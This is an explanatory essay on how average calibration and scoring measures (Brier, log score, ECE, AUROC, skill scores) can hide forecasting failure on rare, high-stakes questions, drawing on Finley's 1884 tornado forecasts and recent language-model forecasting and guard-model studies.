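# How average calibration scores can hide failure on rare, high-stakes questions

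## Probability forecasts and the scores used to judge them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of an event, such as 0.3, or 30%, for rain tomorrow. Weather services issue these forecasts every day, doctors make them about a patient's survival, and banks make them about a borrower's default. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now produce them too. A single forecast is hard to judge because an event with a 30% chance still happens sometimes. So evaluators collect many forecasts, score each against what happened, and average the scores. If most of the questions are common and easy, a forecaster can get a good average while failing on the few questions where a mistake does the most harm.

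Suppose a language model screens requests to a chatbot by estimating the probability that each one is dangerous. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are dangerous, and the model outputs 1% for every request.

If a model gives every request a 1% chance of being dangerous, and 1% of the requests are dangerous, its forecasts match the overall rate. They can be used to estimate how many of the next 10,000 requests will be dangerous. But the model could have produced the same figure without reading any requests. Because the figure is the same for every request, it doesn't help a person with time to check 200 by hand choose which 200, and a random pick would include two dangerous ones on average. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, describes how a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies can get a perfect result on a standard measure of calibration,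 even though it cannot tell cases apart.

Another model separates the requests by risk. It gives 40% to 200 of them, 80 of which are dangerous, and 0.2% to the other 9,800, which include the remaining 20 dangerous requests. This model is as well calibrated as the constant model, but the person with time for 200 checks now finds 80 dangerous requests instead of two.

### Calibration and discrimination

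The base rate is the share of questions on which the event occurs, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. A base-rate forecaster gives every question the base rate as its forecast, as the constant model does, and is the usual reference for measuring skill. A rare question is a yes-or-no question whose event has a probability of 5% or less.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast calibrated if, among all cases given a probability of p, the event happens in 100·p percent. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

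Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The sorting model gives the dangerous requests an average probability of 32% and the harmless ones 0.7%. The constant model gives both groups an average of 1%.

A model can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. The constant model is an example of the first. The sorting model would become an example of the second if every 40% were replaced with 90% and every 0.2% with 50%. The requests would stay in the same order, so discrimination would not change, but the percentages would be badly wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned weather forecasters that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Judging usefulness also requires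 knowing how often the forecaster uses each probability, and the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

### The Brier score and the log score

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his paper starts from a practical nuisance. Forecasters who know how their superiors will mark them can "play the system": they work out which forecast will earn the best mark and issue that one, whatever they think of the weather. He wanted a score that would leave them no reason to do so. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

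$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Under the modern Brier score, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern score. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who can't tell which occasions are more likely to be rainy does best by forecasting 30% every time, which gives a modern score of 0.21. The ten forecasts in the example had a modern score of about 0.095.

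The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains. The log score and the Brier score differ most when a forecast near 0% or 100% turns out to be wrong. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.61. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score rises to 6.91, and after a forecast of zero the log score is infinite.

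Both scores are written here as losses, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work follows this convention. Some older work uses the opposite convention. For example, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the forecaster maximises the score.

Under either convention, a proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. The expected score is

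$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so only reporting the probability they believe minimizes their expected score. Someone who believes the probability is 1% expects a score of 0.0099 from reporting 1%, 0.0100 from reporting zero and 0.0180 from reporting 10%.

One improper score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. Under this score, a forecaster who believes 1% expects a loss of 0.0198 from reporting 1% and only 0.0100 from reporting zero. The score rewards a forecast of zero for any event the forecaster considers less likely than not, which is an especially bad incentive on rare questions. Other scores, such as the misclassification rate, are proper but not strictly proper. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the misclassification rate depends only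 on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a forecaster who believes 1% gets the same score for reporting 49%.

### Measures over a whole set of forecasts

The Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and a term that depends only on the base rate into a single number. Two other measures each assess one property.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between mean stated probability and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its size:

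$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{mean forecast}_b - \text{observed frequency}_b\bigr|$$

Say a model is 90% confident in 800 answers, of which 85% are right, and 60% confident in 200 answers, of which 40% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers makes the measure stable, but it also means that a large error in a small bin can have almost no effect on the total. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore suggests that risk-averse users may care more about the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which is 0.20 here.

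Evaluators compute ECE in two easily confused ways. Some bin forecasts by the probability the model gives the event. Others, following Guo and colleagues, bin them by the model's confidence in the answer it chose and compare that confidence with its accuracy. The constant model is well calibrated by both measures, because its 1% probability for "dangerous" is also 99% confidence in "safe", which is right 99% of the time.

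AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events wrongly flagged as the evaluator lowers the probability that counts as a "yes". *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains the area more intuitively as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. In the paper's example, a reader rated brain scans from 51 patients with an abnormality and 58 without. Across the 2,958 possible pairs, the reader's ratings gave an AUROC of 0.893. A constant forecast ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

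All four measures, worked out for the two models that screen requests:

| | Constant model | Sorting model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | under 0.001 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0068 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.028 |

Forecasting the base rate every time produces both the 0.21 Brier score of Brier's unskilled rain forecaster and a seemingly much better score of 0.0099. A low score alone therefore does not show how much a model uses the information in an individual question. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models on prediction-market questions, compares each model's score with that of a base-rate reference.

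### Three things a language model's probability can be about

Each of these measures compares a probability with an outcome, coded as 1 or 0. With language models, it isn't always obvious what counts as the outcome, because people use the models' probabilities for three different purposes.

A probability can be a forecast of a future event. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses questions such as whether the report for March 2026 will show that US consumer prices rose at least 4.0% over the year. The outcome is what happens by a set date, and a good question names in advance the source that will settle it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, asked on July 1, 2026, about whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous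 quarter. The Office for National Statistics settles the question on August 13. The quarter is already over when the model makes its forecast, but the figure is not yet public.

A probability may also be a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that work through a problem, give an answer and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. The outcome is correct or incorrect, as judged by an automatic checker that compares the answer with the known solution. The base rate is therefore the model's accuracy, so two models can have different base rates on the same questions. If a model is right 99% of the time, its mistakes are the rare events.

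A probability can also express how likely it is that the case at hand is dangerous. Guard models, which are language models that check a chatbot's requests or replies for harmful content, make this kind of judgement. They typically output a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" and no probability, so Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, derive one by rescaling the weights the model puts on the two words so that they sum to one. If "unsafe" has a weight of 0.009 and "safe" has a weight of 0.891, the probability of danger is 0.009/0.9, or 1%. The outcome is the case's label in the test data.

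The last use differs from forecasting because no later event will show whether that label was right. Meteorologists mostly ignore errors in their observations, according to the online guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. That condition is harder to meet on rare questions. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of the 9,900 harmless requests as dangerous, they add 99 false cases to the 100 real ones.

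### Why rare and costly questions matter most

People mostly use probabilities to make decisions, such as whether to block a request or close a runway. The decision threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. It depends on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) notes that guard models in production run at a small false-positive rate because false alarms block harmless traffic.

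If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.5%. The constant model's 1% is above that, so the user acts on all 10,000 requests. If a miss is only 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2% and the user acts on none. The constant model's probabilities are calibrated, but they don't help the user treat one request differently from another at either threshold. With the sorting model, the user acts on the same 200 requests at both thresholds.

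Little of this matters on most ordinary questions, because the decision is obvious or a mistake does little harm. The meteorologists' guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, where the forecast has high quality but little value. Users most need forecasts of rare, costly events such as fog at an airport, but these make up few of the cases in any average.

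There are three main views on what evaluators should do about this. One is to keep a single proper score and average it over many questions, so that nobody gains by misreporting the probability they believe. Another is to report calibration and discrimination separately, so that a model that gives every question the same probability cannot pass on calibration alone. A third is to weight errors by the harm they cause, because a missed danger and a needless check are not equally bad. Much of the disagreement depends on two open questions. The first is whether a score can give rare events more weight without rewarding false alarms, and the case for weighting by harm rests heavily on the answer. The second is whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare ones. If it does, an average over mostly ordinary questions is much better evidence about the dangerous ones than it first appears.

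## How an average score can hide failure on rare events

The three views differ in their remedies but rely on the same arithmetic, much of which dates back to an 1884 argument over tornado forecasts.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

That spring, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he judged whether conditions in each district were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, in most cases over a period of eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results for March to May:

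| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of his forecasts that came true. He was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

The gap comes from the forecasts in the top row of the table. If Finley had changed all 100 of his tornado forecasts to "no tornado", he would have corrected 72 mistakes and made 28 new ones. Forecasting a tornado raises a forecaster's expected percentage correct only when a tornado is more likely than not, which is rarely the case for one district over eight hours.

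The percentage also barely changes with the quality of the warnings. In March, 6 of Finley's 43 tornado forecasts came true, and he was right 93.9% of the time overall. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of 10 came true, and he was right 98.6% of the time overall. Those May forecasts are the only part of his data that beat a constant forecast of "no tornado", which would have been right 97.5% of the time.

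Critics replied within weeks. A letter to *Science* in August 1884, signed only "G.", pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes all season and be right 95% of the time (quoted in Ebert and Milne, 2022, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*). In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert published the 98.2% figure and argued that Finley had classed correct forecasts of a rare event with correct forecasts of frequent ones "without any system of weighting" (reprinted in Halbert, 2021, *Library Series*). Gilbert still thought the forecasts themselves showed progress, and he proposed a fairer way to score them.

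He first ignored the 2,680 easy cases and divided the 28 hits by all the occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28/123, or 22.8%. He then allowed for luck. Someone who issued 100 warnings at random would hit 100 × 51/2,803 tornadoes on average, or about 1.8. Subtracting those lucky hits from both the numerator and denominator gives 21.6%.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 54.9%, and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm, 2.6%, to get a score of 52.3%. A third measure, from the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, gives 14.2%. The same table therefore gives 96.6%, 52.3%, 21.6% or 14.2%, depending on the measure, and Ebert and Milne report that there is still no consensus on how to assess forecasts of rare and severe events. There is much less doubt that Finley had some skill.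 Ebert and Milne calculate that his 28 hits were about 15 times the number expected by chance, yet on percentage correct he ranks below a forecaster with no skill.

Doolittle doubted that correcting for luck was enough. He argued in 1888 that the underlying error was averaging over "heterogeneous classes of predictions". The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen went further and denied that one number could express the worth of a set of forecasts. He preferred to list what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts.

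### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

In 1973, Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. His method starts from the same kind of list as Köppen's, with forecasts grouped by stated probability. Group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of all the questions, the forecaster gives each of them the probability $p_k$, and the event happens in a share $q_k$ of them. The base rate is $b = \sum_k w_k q_k$.

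Within group $k$, a share $q_k$ of the questions costs $(1-p_k)^2$ each and the rest cost $p_k^2$ each. The average cost is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

This is the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k\bigl[(p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)\bigr]$$

The first half of the bracket, averaged over the groups, is the reliability term, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$. It measures the squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) credits this two-part version to an earlier author, Sanders. To get Murphy's three parts, take the other half of the bracket. Its average over the groups equals $b - \sum_k w_k q_k^2$, and the spread of the group frequencies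 around the base rate is

$$\sum_k w_k(q_k-b)^2 = \sum_k w_k q_k^2 - b^2$$

Substituting one into the other gives

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The resolution term is the spread $\sum_k w_k(q_k-b)^2$, and the uncertainty term is $b(1-b)$. Resolution is large when the event is much more frequent in some groups than in others. It is subtracted, so higher resolution gives a lower score, which is better.

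Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same result by comparing three forecasters. The first issues the original forecasts. The second keeps the same groups but corrects each stated probability to the frequency observed in that group. The third always forecasts the base rate. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the base-rate forecaster. Resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on that score, and reliability is how much worse the original forecasts score than the corrected ones.

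The decomposition separates Finley's skill from his mistake if "tornado" is counted as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%. His Brier score is 95 errors in 2,803 forecasts, or 0.0339, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" scores 0.0182. Both have the same uncertainty term, 0.0179. Finley has a resolution of 0.0025 and the constant forecast has none, so his score is worse only because of reliability, 0.0186 against 0.0003. When he forecast a tornado, he was in effect giving a probability of 100% when 28% was right. If he had been able to forecast 28% and 0.9% instead of 100% and 0%, he would have scored 0.0153, better than the constant forecast. His resolution divided by the uncertainty term is 0.142, which equals Doolittle's measure.

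The terms add up exactly only if every forecast in a group is the same number, so putting nearby forecasts in one bin leaves a small remainder. The method used to correct the forecasts can matter more. Siegert uses 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Correcting them with a fitted curve instead of bin frequencies cuts the reliability term from 0.022 to 0.010 and the resolution term from 0.125 to 0.113. Very small bins can make resolution look much too high. If every forecast had its own bin, each observed frequency would be 0 or 1, and even a random guesser would seem to have perfect resolution. When events are rare, a set of thousands of forecasts can still contain only a few dozen events, so the bins with high forecasts are often small.

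### The base rate sets the scale

The forecaster has no influence on the uncertainty term, which changes enormously with the base rate:

| Base rate | Uncertainty term, b(1-b) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 |

A perfect score is zero, so no one can beat the base-rate forecaster by more than that forecaster's own score. This is 0.25 when the base rate is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 1%.

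In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Half of the cells in each phase were cancerous. One group lowered its reliability term by 0.020 after practising with an AI classifier that gave cautious probabilities. That reduction is about twice the entire Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts 1% for an event that occurs 1% of the time.

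Comparing Brier scores across sets with different base rates is misleading. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread, predicts whether a community will use a word at least once in a given year. The Brier score rose from 0.067 in one experiment to 0.115 in another, but the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, rose only from 0.00009 to 0.0003. Nearly all of the increase came from the other two terms, and the paper warns that the two experiments had different base rates.

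Scoring two forecasters on the same questions solves this problem because the uncertainty term is the same for both and cancels when their scores are compared. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares models this way, using only the prediction markets that both forecast. The comparison still gives every question the same weight, whether it is about a coin flip or a rare disaster.

### Calibration without discrimination

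In a set of 10,000 questions, the event happens 100 times. Forecaster A gives a probability of 1% every time, like the constant model that screened requests. All the questions therefore fall into one group, where the stated probability, the observed frequency and the base rate are all 1%. A's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so A's Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.0099.

Forecaster B says 30% on 200 questions, of which 80 turn out to be events, and 0.5% on the other 9,800, of which 20 do. The observed frequencies are 40% and about 0.204%, so B's percentages are too low for the risky group and too high for the safe one. The reliability term is

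$$0.02\,(0.30-0.40)^2 + 0.98\,(0.005-0.00204)^2 \approx 0.0002$$

and the resolution term is

$$0.02\,(0.40-0.01)^2 + 0.98\,(0.00204-0.01)^2 \approx 0.0031$$

B's Brier score is then 0.0002 − 0.0031 + 0.0099, or about 0.0070.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0031 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
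| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Events found by checking 200 questions | 2 on average | 80 |

A is better calibrated on both measures, but B finds 80 of the 100 events. An evaluator who chose on calibration alone would pick A. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem with questions about which cardinal will become pope.

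The Brier score correctly ranks B above A. Even if B raised its forecast for the risky group from 30% to 79%, almost double the true frequency, it would still score slightly better than A. Using a proper score to compare forecasters on the same set of rare questions therefore gives some protection against the empty kind of calibration that A shows. But an evaluator may miss how much the difference matters. A gap of 0.0029 looks negligible to someone used to scores around 0.2, but it is 29% of A's score and reflects the difference between finding 80 events and finding two.

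Resolution is itself an average, and it can hide differences that matter for decisions. The supplement to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* compares two perfectly calibrated systems that screen images at a 50% base rate. The first assigns a probability of 0% to a sixth of the images, 50% to two-thirds and 100% to the remaining sixth. The second assigns 21% to half of the images and 79% to the rest. Both have a resolution of 1/12 and so the same Brier score. A doctor who intervenes above 25% does better with the first system, while a doctor who intervenes only above 50% does better with the second.

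### Small penalties at low probabilities

Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% on all 10,000 questions. That is ten times too low: it implies 10 events, and 100 happen. Resolution is zero, as it is for A, and the reliability term is

$$(0.001-0.01)^2 = 0.000081$$

The Brier score is 0.009981 instead of 0.0099, a difference of less than 1%. Even a flat zero would score only 0.0100.

This happens because the Brier score measures errors in percentage points. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is an error of 0.9 points, and it worsens the score by exactly as much as forecasting 49.1% when the true chance is 50%. Hardly anyone would change a plan because of the second error, but the first would lead a user who should act above 0.5% to ignore all 10,000 questions. A tenfold underestimate of a 50% chance, by contrast, adds 0.2025 to the score, 2,500 times as much as a tenfold underestimate of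 a 1% chance. Likewise, B's forecast is nearly two and a half times the true frequency on 98% of the questions, but this adds less than 0.00001 to its score.

Because the difference in scores is so small, luck can easily reverse the ranking. When two forecasters each repeat a single probability, the Brier score favors the one closer to the observed frequency. A forecast of 0.1% therefore beats a forecast of 1% whenever the observed frequency is below 0.55%, the halfway point. A test of 200 questions with a true probability of 1% has about a 40% chance of producing at most one event, in which case the 0.1% forecast scores better despite being ten times too low. The 1% forecast still has the better expected score, but a test of that size is too small to show it reliably.

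In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues for abandoning the score because of this leniency. In his example, an event has a 10% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 0% while another always says 25%. The 0% forecaster gets the better Brier score, by 0.0125 on average. A forecast of 0 also scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Jewson calls the zero forecast a disaster because it rules out something that does happen. He recommends scores based on likelihood, such as the log score, which penalize it far more severely.

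Jewson acknowledges that his argument appeals to intuition and is not a mathematical proof. Which of two wrong forecasts should get the better score depends on the user, and propriety does not settle it. Someone who should act above 5% would decide correctly with the 25% forecast and wrongly with the zero forecast, while the reverse is true for someone who should act only above 15%. People usually want to act on a severe danger even at a low probability, so Jewson's intuition fits rare disasters better than everyday forecasts.

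### Dilution by common questions

So far every question has had the same low base rate, but most test sets mix questions about rare events with questions about common ones, and the common ones largely determine the average score. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rates scores 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events, for an average of about 0.149.

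A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips scores zero on the rare half and 0.125 on average. Another who learns nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10, which is clearly better. A calibrated forecaster could reach 0.15 by saying 82% or 18% on each coin-flip question, which takes real skill but is far from perfect foresight. Even a calibrated forecaster who says 72% or 28% on each coin flip improves the average as much as one who foresees every rare event.

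| | 50 coin flips | 50 rare questions | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare questions | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Paleka and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. With equal numbers of each kind of question, this is true only when the base rate of the rare events is below about 1%. Telling 40% from 60% gives a resolution of 0.01, while perfect foresight at a 1% base rate gives 0.0099. At the 5% base rate in their own example, perfect foresight gives nearly five times the resolution of telling 40% from 60%. If rare questions make up less than half of the set, the claim also holds at higher base rates, because the gain on each kind of question is weighted by its share of the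 set.

Switching to the log score reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. A base-rate forecaster has a log score of 0.693 on coin flips and 0.056 on events with a 1% base rate. That ratio is about 12 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for the Brier score. In the mixed set, if the better coin-flip forecaster says 82% or 18%, the pooled log scores are 0.335 for that forecaster and 0.347 for the one who is perfect on rare events. The better coin-flip forecaster still ranks first, but the two are now almost level.

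Diluting the rare questions with others can also reverse the Brier score's ranking of forecaster B above forecaster A. If 10,000 coin-flip questions are added to the 10,000 rare ones and B says 50% on all of them, A needs to beat B by only 0.0029 on the coin flips to make up for its worse score on the rare questions. A can do this by saying 56% or 44% on each coin flip, provided the events happen at those rates. A then has the better pooled score but still cannot tell any of the rare events from the other 9,900 cases.

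Scoring the rare questions separately removes the dilution and puts B ahead again. But the penalties are still small, and the forecaster who always says 0.1% still loses only 0.000081. A calibration measure still doesn't expose A, because A's calibration error on the rare questions is zero.

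## The case for a single proper score averaged over many questions

Forecaster A, who says 1% every time, has perfect calibration but loses to forecaster B on the Brier score. People who want evaluators to keep a single proper score can point to that result. They can accept that rare questions weigh little in an average. They claim that when forecasters answer the same questions, a proper score favors whoever comes closest to the true probabilities, and no one can expect to gain by reporting a probability they don't believe. They attribute many complaints about the score to comparisons of results from different sets of questions.

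### Honesty and distance from the truth

Under a proper score, reporting honest probabilities is the best strategy over a whole set of questions as well as on a single one, because the penalties are added together and a forecast on one question has no effect on the penalty for another.

Calibration measures lack this property. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts have come true only 60% of the time can repair her record by saying 80% about events she is practically sure of. Nearly all of them will happen, which pulls the group's frequency up towards 80%. Her calibration error falls, but her forecasts become less informative. Under the Brier score, every such forecast worsens her expected score. If she thinks an event is 99% likely, saying 80% worsens it by 0.0361.

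The score also has a simple meaning when several people answer the same questions. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, treats each event as having a true probability, here $t_i$, which nobody can observe. A forecaster who says $p_i$ on question $i$ has an expected mean Brier score of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-t_i)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}t_i(1-t_i)$$

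The second sum depends only on the questions, so it cancels when an evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from another's. This leaves the difference in their average squared distance from the true probabilities. With enough questions, the evaluator can therefore tell which forecaster is closer to the true probabilities without knowing them.

A defender can even present the score's leniency at low probabilities as a kind of neutrality, since anyone who wants a different penalty has to explain whose decisions it would serve. In Jewson's example, two forecasters give a 10% event probabilities of 0% and 25%, and Hoessly accepts that people may disagree with how the score ranks them. Hoessly would still keep the score but interpret it with care.

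An evaluator can also average a proper score over a mixture of questions without deciding which ones belong together. Splitting a score into reliability and resolution, by contrast, requires groups of comparable forecasts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the usual decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and don't carry over easily to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons.

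### Comparisons across different questions

Much of the dislike of the Brier score comes from treating its value as a grade, although that value depends heavily on the questions. If the true chance of an event rises from 10% to 20%, a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07, seven times as much as a forecasting error of 10 percentage points would worsen it.

Hoessly illustrates this with simulations based on a US health survey in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Forecasts that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 10 points had a median Brier score of 0.064. Forecasts that gave everyone's exact probability of smoking scored 0.168. The overstated forecasts scored better because osteoporosis is rarer and easier to rule out.

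Matching the base rates does not fix this. In two other simulations, the event happened half the time on average. When true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179. When the probabilities bunched around 50%, perfect forecasts scored 0.200.

Luck affects scores even when forecasters answer the same questions. In simulations with 300 people, the score of a perfect osteoporosis forecaster ranged from 0.037 to 0.074 in the middle 95% of runs. When true risks ranged evenly from 0% to 20%, perfect forecasts scored worse than the base-rate forecaster's in 6% of samples of that size. A quarter of the clinical prediction models in a review that Hoessly cites had samples of about 350 or fewer. A defender of the mean score would answer that small samples affect every other measure too, so this is a reason to ask more questions.

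### Skill scores and adjustments for difficulty

The Brier skill score puts a result on a scale set by the base-rate forecaster:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of the base-rate forecaster}}$$

A perfect record gets 1, the base-rate forecaster gets 0, and anyone worse than the base-rate forecaster gets a negative number. Forecaster B's 0.0070 against a base-rate score of 0.0099 gives 0.29, and the better coin-flip forecaster's 0.15 against 0.25 gives 0.40, so B's lead of 0.0029 over the base-rate forecaster no longer looks negligible. Finley gets about −0.9 if his "tornado" forecasts are counted as 100%.

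A skill score of 1 is usually out of reach, especially for rare events. In Hoessly's osteoporosis simulation, the base-rate forecaster scores about 0.065 and a forecaster who knows everyone's true risk scores 0.054, so the highest skill anyone could expect is about 0.17. A skill of 0.10 would be more than half of that maximum.

The reference forecast also needs to be chosen with care. In the mixed set of 50 coin flips and 50 questions with a 5% base rate, the pooled base rate is 27.5%, and forecasting 27.5% every time scores 0.199. A forecaster who knows only which half a question comes from scores 0.149, which gives a skill of 0.25 even though that forecaster cannot tell any rare event from the other cases in its half.

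One reference is no longer enough when forecasters answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes this problem on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. New models answer new questions, so plain Brier scores would favor those that got easier ones. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the score. For prediction-market questions on the main leaderboard, that estimate is the squared error of the market price.

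Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to an event that the market prices at 30%, and it happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.36 and the market's is 0.49, so subtracting the market's error gives an adjusted score of −0.13. Another forecaster gives a 10% chance to an event that the market prices at 3%, and it does not happen. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0009, for an adjusted score of about +0.009. The second forecaster has a much better raw score, but only the first did better than the market.

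Forecasters can't change the amount the institute subtracts, so the adjustment gives them no new reason to misreport. It also leaves the ranking unchanged when everyone answers the same questions. When they answer different questions, it works fully only if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on hard and easy ones. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, found instead that the average entrant does better relative to the market where the market is less certain. But the effect on the comparison with humans was tiny, because the humans' mix of questions happened to offset it.

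### What KalshiBench found

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses the skill score to test five models from late 2025 on KalshiBench. The benchmark's 300 questions come from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and closed after the models' training data ended. The answer was "yes" for 40% of them, so the base-rate forecaster scores 0.24. The last column below sums Nel's counts of forecasts at 50% or higher.

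| | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score | Forecasts of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 61% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 76% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | over 99% |

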